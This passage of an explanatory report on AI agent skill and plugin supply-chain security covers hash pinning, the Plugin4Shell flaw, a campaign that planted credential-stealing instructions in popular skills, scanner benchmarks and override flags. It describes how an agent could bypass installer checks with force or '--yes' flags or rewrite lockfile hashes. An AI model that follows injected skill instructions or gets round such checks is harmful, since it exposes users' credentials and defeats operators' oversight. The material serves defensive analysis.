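The two designs could work together. An OpenClaw policy program could run DefenseClaw's scanner on the staged files and block any skill with a serious finding, while the watcher covered skills that were added without the installer. The operator would probably have to raise OpenClaw's ten-second limit, because DefenseClaw's skill scanner can also call a language model.

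## Keeping the verdict tied to the files that run

An installation check inspects a skill once, but the agent may load it weeks later and will use whatever files it finds then. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU). Because the files can change during that gap, a skill that correctly passed the check may no longer be safe when it runs.

What the agent uses can differ from what the scanner examined in three ways:

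- The installed files are not the ones the scanner approved, because the installer fetched the wrong files or something altered them afterwards.
- The publisher releases an update, and the agent runs it on the strength of the old verdict.
- The package stays the same, but it tells the agent to fetch a web page or a program, and that content changes.

### Hashes and pins

A hash changes whenever the files change. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the text "123" begins with a665a459, while the hash of "1234" begins with 03ac6742. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So an installer can store the hash of the files that passed a check and compare it with the hash of the files it is about to use.

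Git also identifies each commit by a hash, which is usually 40 characters long. A marketplace can use it to pin a plugin, so that everyone who installs the plugin should get the commit that a reviewer approved. In GitHub Copilot's format, a catalogue entry with a pin looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "meeting-notes",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
    "repo": "example-org/meeting-notes",
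    "ref": "v1.0.0",
    "sha": "8c1f4e0b7a92d35c6e18f04b9d27a36c5e80b1f4"
  }
}
```

The `ref` line names a tag, a label that the publisher can usually move to a different commit. The `sha` line names the commit itself. GitHub's *CLI plugin reference* describes installs pinned by `sha` as "immune" to later changes to tags and branches. Awesome Copilot, the marketplace built into Copilot's command-line tool, asks plugin submitters for a full commit hash or a release tag that cannot move.

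Version numbers are less reliable. PHP Boy Scout's *Three commits ahead of its own version number* (2026), a post by the maintainer of a small Claude Code marketplace, describes an innocent example. People install whatever is on the main branch of the marketplace's Git repository, so if the maintainer adds features before changing the version number, users receive new code under the old number. An automated check now rejects changes whose version number is out of date. This helps honest publishers keep their numbers accurate, but a malicious one would not run the check.

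An approval therefore protects only as much as the label it refers to.

| What the approval names | What can change without a new approval |
|---|---|
| A skill's name | Everything, because later versions keep the name |
| A version number | The files, if the publisher reuses the number |
| A branch | The files, with every new commit |
| A tag | The files, if the publisher moves the tag |
| A commit or content hash | Nothing, if the client checks what it received |

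### Plugin4Shell

Four major coding agents did not meet the condition in the table's last row. In September 2026, the security company AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four accepted a pinned commit from a marketplace but never checked that the files they obtained belonged to that commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. According to AIR, the victim only had to have a plugin installed from a trusted marketplace and did not need to click anything.

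The missing check is very short. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line of code. In pseudocode, with the refusal written out, it is:

```text
obtained = commit identifier of the files in the plugin folder
if obtained is not the pinned commit:
    delete the files and refuse the installation
```

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and published the results on 6 October.

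| Agent | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported, and none found in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

AIR had found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code do not mention the flaw, and Digital Matters found no public advisory from any of the vendors. An administrator who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

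AIR has an interest in making the danger sound large because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, which it says the flaw did not affect. Its statement that millions of agents were vulnerable refers to how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. But there is strong evidence that the flaw existed, since the changelog for Codex 0.146.0 lists a change that verifies the commits of Git plugins.

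A better scanner would not have helped, because the scanner's verdict on the reviewed commit could be correct. A marketplace could not fully solve the problem either, because the agent fetches the pinned commit on the user's machine. The Agent Plugins standard does not require this comparison, so a client can conform without making it.

### Clean skills that later turned malicious

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported a campaign that used the second kind of gap. On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills. By 5 July they were listed on skills.sh, and one had 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals, so a scanner would have been correct to approve them that day.

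The attacker added malicious instructions to the skills on 11 July. By then, the six skills had 46,600 installs and had reached eighth place on the site's 24-hour trending list. The malware delivered through them searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and keys to remote servers. Zenity calls the pattern "marketplace TOCTOU", because the listings could gain installs and a reputation before their contents became harmful.

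By 2 August, the install counters for the whole family of skills had passed 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller. The site counts installs, not people, and one user could account for several because many of the skills referred to one another.

Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August, three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel, Microsoft and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report. The same attacker had published two packages to PyPI that contained a credential stealer, and defenders there found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Two packages are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that skill marketplaces could detect malicious releases much sooner than they do.

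Other publishers' skills can change hands too. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents. A user who had judged these skills by their authors' reputations would have been relying on people who no longer controlled them.

Zenity's case also involved the third kind of gap. The added instructions told agents to download a program from the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace it without changing the skill again. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless test skill, which AIR built around an outside web page, passed every scanner the firm tried. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

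### What each remedy covers

No single remedy closes all three gaps.

| Remedy | Installed files differ from those checked | Publisher updates the package | Outside content changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash after download | Catches a wrong download | No protection | No protection |
| Compare the hash at every load, using a lockfile | Also catches later tampering | Keeps the new version out until it has approval | No protection |
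| Grant trust to a hash instead of a name | Helps only if a program compares the hashes | The old approval no longer applies | No protection |
| Run a new check on every update | No protection | Catches what the scanner can recognise | No protection |
| Rescan the marketplace every day | No protection | Catches some changes, up to a day late | Catches some, if the scanner also reads the outside content |
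| Ban remote instructions | No protection | No protection | Removes the ones the scanner can recognise |

### Lockfiles and approvals that expire

According to Li and colleagues, one of the most serious structural weaknesses of skills is that a single approval grants lasting trust. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved it, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. An approval tied to a hash of the skill's files would expire as soon as those files changed, though it would not have stopped a skill that was malicious from the start.

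A lockfile is a practical way to store such approvals. Programmers already use lockfiles for software libraries, such as `package-lock.json` for npm. *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes one for agents, called `seal.json`. After someone reviews a plugin, the lockfile records the SHA-256 hash of every file in it. Before each load, the agent computes the hashes again and flags or blocks the plugin if any file has changed, is missing or is new. Checking for new files is important for skills, because an attacker could leave every reviewed file alone and add another for the agent to read.

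Seal is a specification, so it protects only users whose agents or tools implement it. Its check is a hard gate only when it blocks loading instead of flagging a problem. Seal keeps the lockfile in the project's repository, where colleagues can review changes to it, but a coding agent normally has permission to write there. An agent that changed a plugin could also update the plugin's recorded hash, and the next load would succeed before any colleague saw the change. A mandatory check therefore has to keep the approved hashes somewhere the agent cannot write.

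Outside of skills, some software already refuses to run without a matching hash. capa's *Plugin lockfile* describes a program for running laboratory hardware that, in production mode, refuses any outside plugin whose hash has no matching entry. Development mode doesn't enforce this rule. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Version and Verify Security Configurations* (2026) describes how NemoClaw, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes, checks the hash of its security configuration at every launch. If the hash is wrong, NemoClaw stops the launch before creating a sandbox. NVIDIA also uses an automated test to reject code changes that would replace a sandbox image's fixed hash with a movable label.

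A confirmation prompt is a weaker response to a mismatch. According to OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden npm plugin and hook install integrity flow*, OpenClaw prints a warning and asks for confirmation if a downloaded package no longer matches its stored hash. The `--yes` flag, meant for automated runs, skips the question, and an agent with shell access could pass it.

The order of the steps also affects whether a hash comparison works. Suppose an installer scans a staged folder and then computes its hash. If another program changes a file during the scan, the installer will record the altered file as approved. The installer should compute the hash before the scan and again on the installed copy, and refuse the package if the two hashes differ. The agent's software should also read each instruction file only once and give the model the same bytes that it compared with the lockfile.

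Scripts need more care because the agent may run them hours after it loads the skill's description. A comparison at the start of the session would miss a script that changed afterward. The operator can make the skill's folder read-only or require another comparison right before each script runs.

### A new check for every update

Keeping every skill at its approved version would prevent silent updates, but users would also miss security fixes. Operators therefore need a quick way to approve new versions. OpenClaw's install policy, for example, automatically checks each update before it replaces the old version.

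In many products, new files can take effect at more than one point. Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* records that the company's coding agent now enforces its plugin policy during discovery, installation, enabling and update. The entry appears under fixes, which suggests that the agent previously failed to enforce the policy at one or more of these points.

By default, Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder. Users can turn this off, or turn on automatic updates for marketplaces they have added. A project's settings cannot turn them on, which prevents a downloaded repository from arranging its own updates.

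When a marketplace is in a local folder, Copilot loads its plugins directly from that folder, so an edit takes effect in the next session without an update command. A check that ran only on updates would miss the edit. OpenClaw's linked plugin folders have a similar gap, because the install policy runs when someone creates the link. In both cases, comparing hashes at load would detect the change.

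Rescanning covers a different problem, where the files haven't changed but the scanner has improved or researchers have learned something new about the publisher. If the scanner can recognise a change, a daily scan like the one in ClawHub's original pipeline leaves users exposed for up to 24 hours, compared with three weeks in Zenity's case.

Changing a skill's verdict on a marketplace does not remove copies that users have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* relays Zenity's warning that users must delete the Paperclip copies themselves. An installer could keep a list of installed hashes and regularly check them against the marketplace's current verdicts. The agent's software could then stop loading any skill newly marked unsafe while the operator investigated.

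### Why outside content escapes an installation check

Suppose a skill contains one instruction, to read a company's setup page and follow the steps there. The scanner opens the page on Monday and finds ordinary advice. On Friday, the page's owner replaces it with an instruction to send away the user's passwords. The skill's hash is the same, the lockfile still matches, and no update triggers another check, so even a scanner that made no mistakes on Monday would not catch the change.

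The one useful exception is outside content that is supposed to stay the same, such as a particular installer or data file. The skill can include the file's hash, and a program can download the file and refuse it if the hash differs. The program has to do the check, because a line in SKILL.md asking the agent to compare the hashes would only be advisory. This method cannot work for a page that is supposed to change, such as a weather forecast or a list of current prices.

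An unpinned dependency creates the same problem less obviously. A plugin might start its MCP server by downloading the latest version of an npm package. The plugin's own files would never change, but the server could run different code each week. An installation check should refuse such a plugin or require it to name an exact version and hash.

A marketplace or operator could also ban skills from following remote instructions. Publishers would have to copy setup steps and reference documents into the package, where the scanner can read them and the hash covers them. But the copies go out of date, so a skill for using a company's software might give obsolete commands until its author released a new version.

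Banning remote instructions would give attackers fewer ways to direct the agent, but some would remain. A scanner might miss instructions that depend on outside content, and many useful skills have to read web pages, messages or search results, any of which may contain a prompt injection.

The remaining protection must work while the agent is running. Network rules can limit which sites the agent contacts, file permissions can keep it out of private documents, and a separate reviewer can check risky actions before they happen. These controls apply when the agent acts, even if the outside content has just changed.

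Several coding agents offer such controls. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code has added modes that isolate its file and network access since Anthropic introduced skills. According to GitHub's release notes, Copilot's command-line tool has a shell sandbox and lists of blocked web addresses that a trusted repository can extend. Users can turn the sandbox off for a session with a flag, so it is mandatory only if the operator controls how the session starts. According to OpenAI's release notes, Codex denies network access if an update to its policy fails, an example of failing closed.

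A list of permitted sites is safer than a list of blocked ones, but it isn't enough if the skill depends on its author's own site. The operator has to permit that site for the skill to work, and the agent can then send data to it as well as read from it. For such a skill, it is more important to run the agent without access to passwords or private files that the site's owner could ask it to send.

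The right limits also depend on what the skill needs, which the skill format does not require authors to declare. Li and colleagues argue that without a binding declaration, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is adequate. An operator can start with no network access and add sites as the skill requests them, but someone must then decide whether the skill's purpose justifies each request.

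## What the checks detect and miss

A mandatory check enforces the scanner's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Scanners use different methods, so they miss different threats and wrongly flag different legitimate skills.

### Kinds of scanner

The simplest check scans for known malware. VirusTotal, for example, combines the results of dozens of antivirus engines. This type of check rarely flags a harmless skill, but it can miss new malware and harmful instructions written in plain English.

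A pattern scanner searches code and text for patterns common in attacks, such as dangerous commands. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes this analysis as fast and deterministic, so the same skill always gets the same result. However, the scanner cannot determine a command's purpose, and a guide to protecting passwords may contain the same commands as a program that steals passwords.

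Program analysis follows data from one step to the next. Reading a file and sending data over the network are both ordinary actions, but a skill that reads a private key and sends it to a stranger is probably malicious. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, extend this method to written instructions. Their scanner, SCS, works in three steps:

1. A language model translates each instruction into simple program statements, such as "read this file" and "send this data".
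2. SCS joins these statements to the skill's code in a single graph. It tracks whether each piece of data comes from a trusted source, how sensitive it is and what it could be used to do.
3. Fixed rules decide whether the result is dangerous.

The model translates the instructions but does not judge the skill. In a sample of 400 instruction steps, 92.5 to 94.5 percent of the translations were correct, depending on the model. SCS can still miss behaviour that its rules do not cover, or data that is only known when the skill runs.

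A language model can also read the whole skill and judge whether its actions fit its stated purpose. This is the most flexible method, but the text of a malicious skill can sway the model's judgment.

Another method compares what a skill declares with what it does. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that sorts a skill's behaviour into 29 capabilities and checks whether its description mentions each one. This can expose a hidden capability, but honest developers also leave capabilities out of their descriptions. Unit 42 examined 49,943 OpenClaw skills and found at least one mismatch in 80 percent of them. Of the mismatches it classified, it attributed 81.1 percent to oversights by developers.

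A sandbox test runs the skill on an isolated machine and records what it does. This gives direct evidence of harm, but a skill that does nothing harmful during the test may still cause harm later.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills: VirusTotal, a pattern scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9 percent were flagged by just one, and only 468 were flagged by all three. ClawHub's final review rated 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills that the review rated suspicious. A language model that saw the scanners' results did the final review, so the review can't show which scanner was right. But an operator who blocked only the skills that all three flagged would lose most of the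 benefit of using three scanners.

### The benchmarks of 2026

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench from 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from real attacks, generated 3,214 that they confirmed by running them, and took 27 from scanners' own test suites. The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. The table shows six of the twelve scanner configurations they tested.

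| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G, based on a language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk, fixed rules only | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that use a language model detected far more attacks than the others but also flagged many more benign skills. VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate is probably lower than its true rate, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

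Attacks in written instructions were harder to detect than attacks in code. A.I.G detected 99.2 percent of the code attacks and 74.8 percent of the instruction attacks. Cisco's fixed rules detected 46.9 and 18.7 percent, respectively.

VirusTotal's detection rate is 21.6 percent overall and 87.9 percent for the 703 skills from real attacks. Most of those 703 skills delivered malware that antivirus engines could recognise. VirusTotal therefore defends well against attackers who repeat what worked in early 2026, but poorly against the wider range of attacks that Guo and colleagues generated.

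In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how much a scanner can detect without running a skill or using a language model. They made 266 malicious samples of 16 types, mostly by adding attacks to real skills, and mixed them with 2,000 benign skills. Their scanner detected 62.4 percent of the malicious samples. It found 93 percent of the data-theft samples and 42 percent of the prompt injections, but none of the 11 samples that damaged the user's files. Code that deletes a folder looks the same whether or not the user wants it deleted. Some of the 16 types had only two or three samples, so their detection rates are very rough.

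*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner, MalSkills, that combines program analysis with a language model's judgement. On the paper's own benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, it detected 92 of the malicious skills and flagged only five benign ones. Zhao and colleagues later ran it on their own benchmark of 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Averaged over five language models, it detected 93.7 percent of the malicious skills but, judging by its accuracy score, also flagged about 60 percent of the benign ones. SCS detected 95.2 percent of the malicious skills and flagged about 24 percent of the benign ones.

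### Why the scores are not comparable

Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each found that their own scanner performed best overall on the benchmark they had built. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. All three teams and Guo and colleagues also tested Cisco's scanner, and its results varied greatly.

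| Test of Cisco's scanner | Language model | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | 96% | 23% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 37% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Average of five models | 90% | About 53% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | None | 36% | 10% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | None | 91% | 55% |

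The choice of model explains some of the variation. When Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills with five different models, its detection rate ranged from 70 to 95 percent and its false-alarm rate from 5 to 24 percent.

The studies also counted verdicts differently. Truong-Le and colleagues treated a skill as malicious if the number of alerts reached a threshold, which they chose using a separate set of skills. Wang and colleagues left out skills that a scanner rated only as suspicious.

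A scanner's score depends just as much on the benign skills it is tested on. Popular skills often run commands and use passwords, so they look riskier than the average skill. SCS flagged about 24 percent of the benign skills in its benchmark, but only 3.7 percent of the 66,157 ClawHub skills that Zhao and colleagues scanned later. An operator choosing a scanner would probably learn more by testing it on the skills they already use than by comparing published scores.

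### Malicious skills that passed

Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. Two stole information from Macs, and two used agents for their publishers' financial gain. JFrog had publicly reported one of the five in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five skills are too few to estimate how often ClawHub's checks failed, and ClawHub has since changed its scanners.

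Wang and colleagues found a larger number, confirming 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, 230 of them on ClawHub. In June, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that every scanner it tested passed malicious skills, and that three of its four test skills took less than an hour to make.

### False alarms

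Workloft, a small company that runs a group of AI agents, tried SkillSpector's fixed rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Thirty were the company's own skills, and most of the others came from a plugin catalogue. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report 276 findings of high or critical severity. They read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or outdated practices, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms concerned text that quoted an attack to warn the agent against it.

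The scanner blocked nine of ten planted malicious skills. With the same settings, it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default settings, which use an overall risk score, would have let four of the ten malicious skills through.

In September, Churchill (2026) reported in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that almost all of the 15 were official plugins, and advised against ever letting the scanner block installations automatically. By November the company had changed its mind and was running the scanner before adding anything to its skills folder, but it treated a block as a reason for a person to look at the skill.

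False alarms are a problem for large marketplaces too. ClawHub's review rated 25,504 skills suspicious, 38 percent of those in Koc and colleagues' data. Blocking all of them would make much of the marketplace unusable.

Sandbox tests may help. Truong-Le and colleagues built a scanner that gives a language model the results of a pattern search and a sandbox test. The scanner detected 85 percent of the malicious skills and flagged only five of the 60 benign ones. The sandbox evidence accounted for most of the improvement over a model that only read the skill. Running each skill takes longer than reading it, so this method suits a marketplace better than an installer with a ten-second limit.

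### How common malicious skills are

The number of false alarms an operator should expect per real threat depends on how common malicious skills are. Estimates of this from large surveys in 2026 differ by a factor of about thirty.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries. Pattern searches and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran these in a sandbox, where 762 showed some sign of harmful behaviour. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16 percent of the original collection.

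This is a minimum, because the researchers examined a sample of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93 percent of the sample contained behaviour that the sandbox test had not triggered. If all of that behaviour were malicious, the share would be about 4 percent, but the study does not establish how much of it was.

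Unit 42's estimate of 5.0 percent refers to 2,490 skills that appeared to contain a multi-stage attack chain, such as reading a secret and then sending it elsewhere. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), the paper behind this figure, calls these chains "predicted". Unit 42 describes the skills as candidates for review and did not run them to confirm the attacks. A legitimate tool that reads an access key and sends it to the service that issued it could look much the same.

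| Survey | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Sandbox evidence and two reviewers |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Scanner result and human review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | ClawHub's automated verdict |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Scanner result, sandbox evidence and human review |
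| Unit 42 | 49,943 | 2,490 | 5.0% | Prediction by a classifier |

Duplicate skills and collection dates also affect these figures. Two publishers accounted for 88 percent of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, so one campaign can greatly change the total. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, but *Technical Report* (2026), which describes 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, counted a skill again if its author had republished it under another name. Zhao and colleagues collected their skills in April, and by mid-July only 23 of the 627 malicious ones were still identifiable in ClawHub's records.

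### What a block means

Suppose a gate checks 10,000 skills with a scanner that detects 90 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10 percent of benign ones. That false-alarm rate is lower than that of any scanner in the MalSkillBench table that uses a language model. The results depend heavily on whether 0.16 or 5 percent of the skills are malicious.

| Result for 10,000 skills | 0.16% malicious | 5% malicious |
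|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 16 | 500 |
| Malicious skills blocked | 14.4 | 450 |
| Malicious skills approved | 1.6 | 50 |
| Benign skills blocked | 998.4 | 950 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.4% | 32% |
| Share of approved skills that are malicious | 0.018% | 0.58% |

In the first case, about 70 skills are blocked for each malicious one. The general formula is:

```text
share of correct blocks = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

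p = share of skills that are malicious
d = share of malicious skills that the scanner detects
f = share of benign skills that it wrongly flags
```

If 0.16 percent of the items checked are malicious, even perfect detection would raise the share of blocks that are correct only from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would raise that share to about 13 percent, and reducing it to 0.1 percent would raise the share to 59 percent. Developers who want people to take blocks seriously should therefore focus on reducing false alarms.

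Field results cover much of this range. Liu and colleagues found that, of the skills flagged by the best scanner they tried without sandbox tests, at most 1.1 percent were malicious. Wang and colleagues did far better with MalSkills, which flagged 620 of 150,108 skills. Reviewers confirmed that 400 of those, or 65 percent, were malicious. The other 220 amount to a false-alarm rate of about 0.15 percent. However, nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed, and a scanner that flags few skills could get a similar result while missing many attacks.

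### Is a weak mandatory check worthless?

These numbers support a serious objection to mandatory scanning. If nearly every block is a mistake, people will start to see blocks as a nuisance. An approval may also persuade them that a skill is safe when the scanner has missed the attack.

The check can still be useful when most of the skills it blocks are harmless. In the first case above, it reduces the share of malicious skills among those users can install from 0.16 to 0.018 percent, or to about a ninth.

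The calculation assumes that attackers do not adapt. A determined attacker can test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it, so the scanner may detect almost none of that attacker's skills. But many attackers have relied on volume instead. Two accounts published most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and VirusTotal detected nearly all of the ones that delivered malware. A mandatory scan would have stopped much of that campaign, but would be much less useful against a careful attacker with a particular target.

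A better objection is that the checks can give false assurance. ClawHub displayed a "Pass" rating for at least one of the malicious skills that Unit 42 found. An installer can reduce this risk by refusing any skill the check hasn't approved, without telling users that approved skills are safe. Operators should also avoid giving agents more access just because a scan is in place.

If the scan were optional, the scanner would make the same mistakes, users could still misread a clean result, and some malicious skills would never be scanned. But a false alarm does more harm when the check is mandatory, because the user cannot ignore it. A mandatory check with a weak scanner therefore needs either a quick route to human review or a narrower set of findings that block installation.

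### Scanning to raise the attacker's cost

Scanning is fast enough to apply to every skill. SkillSpector's fixed rules took about 3.5 seconds per skill at Workloft, and Chen and colleagues' scanner can process more than 100 skills a second. Chen and colleagues suggest sending only the most doubtful 2 percent to a language model, which would cost about a fiftieth as much as having the model read every skill.

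The best argument for using several kinds of scanner is that attackers have to do more work to run large campaigns. An attacker who could once upload hundreds of copies of the same malicious skill now has to make versions that pass every scanner, and may have to start again whenever the scanners improve. NVIDIA recommends blocking the release of any skill with critical or high-severity findings until someone fixes or formally accepts them.

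This approach needs a hard gate on every route, because attackers could otherwise avoid the extra cost by using an unscanned one.

### Limiting skills to approved sources

Because scanners are weak, Trail of Bits instead recommends that organisations keep their own lists of approved skills, and strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. The organisation would control who can add or update skills, and would fix each skill to a specific version. Trail of Bits publishes its own curated collection.

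With an approved list, the installer only has to confirm that someone the organisation trusts has approved this version, instead of judging a stranger's code. To get onto the list, an attacker has to deceive a reviewer or take over a trusted publisher's account, and has fewer chances to experiment than with a public scanner. If the reviewers are competent, the list will also contain far fewer malicious skills.

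Publishers can provide some of the evidence. NVIDIA scans the skills in its own collection before publication, signs them, and supplies a document describing each skill's owner, dependencies and limitations. After downloading a skill, a user can check the signature to confirm that the files have not changed since NVIDIA signed them, but this does not prove that they are safe.

The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing. A company whose agents use 50 skills can review all of them, but no company could carefully read the tens of thousands on ClawHub. Someone who runs an agent at home would have to rely on another organisation's list and do without any skills not on it.

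Curation needs a hard gate even more than scanning does, because a list of approved skills is only a recommendation if the agent can install others. The gate only has to compare a skill's hash with the hashes on the list, so it can be very simple.

### Limiting what any skill can do

Containment protects the user even when both the scanner and the reviewer are wrong. If a skill runs in a sandbox without access to passwords, it cannot steal them, however convincing its instructions are. The sandbox places the same limits on outside content that changes after the scan.

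Containment is less effective when the harm comes from access that the skill needs. A malicious email skill, for example, could send private information through the email access it needs to work. Limiting access to files and passwords also might not have stopped the two skills that Unit 42 found using agents for financial gain.

If all skills run under the same strict limits, they don't need approval at installation. The limits must be mandatory, so that neither the agent nor a skill can relax them. If an operator wants to give some skills more access than others, installation needs an approval step to determine which skills qualify.

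*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes four verification levels for skills: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the declared level, a trusted signer vouches that the skill stays within its stated capabilities, and a person must approve any irreversible action outside them. At the tested level, the skill has also passed adversarial tests and can take irreversible actions within its stated capabilities without approval each time, but the system logs them. The formal level requires a machine-checked proof. The agent's software rejects any skill labeled with a higher level than its signer is authorized to grant.

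Levels like these could also make false alarms less disruptive. The software could still run the roughly 1,000 benign skills that the scanner flagged in the example, but without access to passwords or the network until a person had reviewed them. Few agents could do this now, because skills normally share all the access of the agent's session.

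## Who may override a refusal

Scanners wrongly block many legitimate packages, so somebody will eventually want to override a refusal and install the package anyway. An override helps people who have good reason to disagree with the scanner, but it also helps anyone who can persuade those people or act in their name, including an agent.

### The case for an override

Wu Long, in *Security Gates With No Keys*, describes trying to install a community plugin that starts coding programs from within OpenClaw. The scanner then built into OpenClaw found code that runs shell commands and refused the installation. The finding was accurate, but any plugin that starts other programs must contain such code. Wu Long reports that the flag `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` did not override the refusal, and that a `--trust` flag mentioned in community documentation did not exist.

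Wu Long concludes that "Every deny must have a documented allow" and names npm, VS Code, Docker and Homebrew as products that warn loudly, document the override and log the decision.

One argument for this principle is that the owner of a machine answers for what it does and may have information the scanner lacks, for instance from reading the plugin's code. OpenClaw takes a similar view in a post about its security plans. It expects plugins to keep arriving from GitHub, private registries and files that people send each other, and it does not want to "pretend users do not own their own machines".

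The other main argument is that users who cannot override a refusal will bypass the check. A user who controls the machine can copy the plugin into place by hand or turn the check off. Both are worse than a documented exception for one package, because copying by hand leaves no installation record and a disabled check stays disabled for the next package. Many users of coding agents already turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

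These arguments show that someone should be able to allow a refused package, but not that it should be whoever typed the install command. A company meets Wu Long's principle if a colleague can grant the exception, and a home user meets it if the exception requires a separate administrator account.

### The case against

Malicious publishers can also benefit from an override, because it gives them another route to the agent. The Privateclaw listing on ClawHub, for example, recommended OpenClaw's force flag. A web page of installation tips could give the same advice, and an agent trying to finish a task could find the flag in the installer's help text. The flag's name includes the word "dangerously", which may make a person hesitate but does not prevent a program from using it.

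The ownership argument also applies only to the owner. A command-line flag works for any program running under the owner's account, which usually includes the agent. If the agent uses the flag, the owner has not made the decision.

Even when the owner does decide, they may not have read what they are approving.

### How often people approve without reading

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission to run commands or open files. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful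 about its actions.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot establish a cause, but it gives little reason to expect publicity about malicious skills to make people read warnings.

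*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably worse.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

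Letting people set rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) tested the idea with 113 people who had no professional software background and who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who decided on each action individually or relied on a reviewing model. The rule writers set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

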